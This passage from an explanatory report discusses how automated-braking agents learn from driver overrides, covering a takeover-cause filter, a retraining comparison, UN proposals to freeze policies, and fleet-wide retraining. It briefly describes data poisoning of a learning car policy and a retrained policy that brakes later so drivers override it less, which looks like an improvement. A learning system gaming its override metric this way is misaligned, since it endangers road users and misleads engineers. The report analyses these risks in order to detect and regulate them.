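Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DRARL*, try to identify the cause of a takeover before learning from it. Their software searches the recording for the first moment when another road user did something the agent had almost never encountered in training, such as a pedestrian speeding up when most would have waited. If it finds no such moment, it classes the takeover as casual and discards it.

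The software correctly found no cause in 92.5 percent of 2,400 test cases meant to represent casual takeovers, though these were moments of normal driving rather than real takeovers. It also recognised 94.7 percent of 600 simulated cases in which the policy was not at fault because the sensors had missed rubbish on the road.

When the software found a cause, it rebuilt the situation in a simulator and retrained the agent there by reinforcement learning. The table compares this with replaying the recording unchanged and with choosing the starting moment at random. "Stuck" means the car failed to get through without crashing.

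| Retraining method | Person crosses: crashed | Person crosses: stuck | Car cuts in: crashed | Car cuts in: stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of the recording | 45% | 0% | 42% | 0% |
| Random starting moment | 12% | 39% | 35% | 15% |
| Identified cause | 0% | 18% | 6% | 13% |

Starting at the moment of the takeover brought almost no improvement, because the mistake had usually happened earlier. When the starting moments were random, the agent learned to avoid the wrong things and often failed to move on. In braking, this would cause more false activations and therefore more overrides to learn from.

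Zhou and colleagues look for the cause of an override only in the unusual behaviour of other road users. If the agent brakes for a shadow while everyone else is driving normally, their software finds no cause and discards the driver's override as casual, even though an engineer would need that evidence to correct the false activation.

A better filter would estimate what would have happened without the override, as Betschinske and Peters do for automatic braking. If the agent's plan would have led to a collision, the takeover was a correction. If the agent was braking and the car would have been safe without braking, the driver was justified in cancelling it. Unclear cases could go to a human reviewer or stay out of the training data, though leaving them out can introduce bias.

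### Frozen policies and approved updates

UN experts drafting guidance on AI in vehicles think a safety system should not keep learning in the customer's car. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, retraining produces a new version, which the manufacturer must validate and verify again, have reassessed, and deliver as a controlled update under UN Regulation 156, which covers vehicle software updates. The text is a reference document and not yet a rule. The group plans to submit it formally for the June 2027 session of WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle regulations, according to an agenda published by GlobalAutoRegs.

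The main reason for freezing the policy is that approval tests apply only to the version tested. If each car kept learning, two cars of the same model could brake differently within weeks, and neither would be running the version that passed. Drivers would find it harder to predict how their car will behave, and investigators would need a copy of the exact policy running at the time of a crash.

A policy that keeps learning is also open to manipulation. In an earlier UN discussion recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, the carmakers' association OICA named "poisoned data" as a major issue. El Mhamdi and colleagues similarly note that Adam could brake on purpose to teach Bob's car something dangerous. In the same UN discussion, France's expert welcomed the principle of validating software and then freezing it, and the expert from ITU, the UN telecommunications agency, suggested considering a general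 ban on online learning in cars.

Freezing the agent's learned behaviour delays corrections. Suppose a fault causes one false activation per million kilometres, and the cars that have it drive 10 million kilometres a day. If a corrected version takes 90 days to train, test and approve, the fault causes 900 more false activations during that time. Letting each car learn separately would not help much, because a car that covers 15,000 km a year would meet this fault about once in 67 years. If cars immediately shared what they learned, they could correct the fault sooner, but a wrong lesson would spread just as quickly.

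Freezing the policy is a greater drawback in everyday driving, where one car gathers enough data to learn from. Within weeks, the car could learn that its driver prefers a longer gap or brakes earlier for junctions, and adapting to this might prevent many small conflicts. A carmaker can recover some of that benefit by testing a range of settings in advance and letting the car choose among them, while keeping the emergency braking policy fixed.

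Regulators also need to know how a frozen policy performs after approval. The group's April 2026 draft (GlobalAutoRegs, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026) considers risks at five stages, one of which is monitoring in use. Overrides are an obvious thing to monitor, and the same logs can be used to retrain the policy. Ren and colleagues' method suits this because it learns from stored recordings. A carmaker could then send the retrained model to cars as an update.

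Freezing the agent stops it from learning to avoid its own driver's overrides, but the bias can return when the carmaker retrains on data from the whole fleet. If the logs link each bad outcome to what the agent requested rather than to what the brakes did, the next version may start braking later in every car at once. Drivers would then probably override it less often than the old version, which could look like an improvement. To detect this, the carmaker can run both versions on the same recorded hazards and compare how early each begins to brake and how often the driver would still have had time to cancel.
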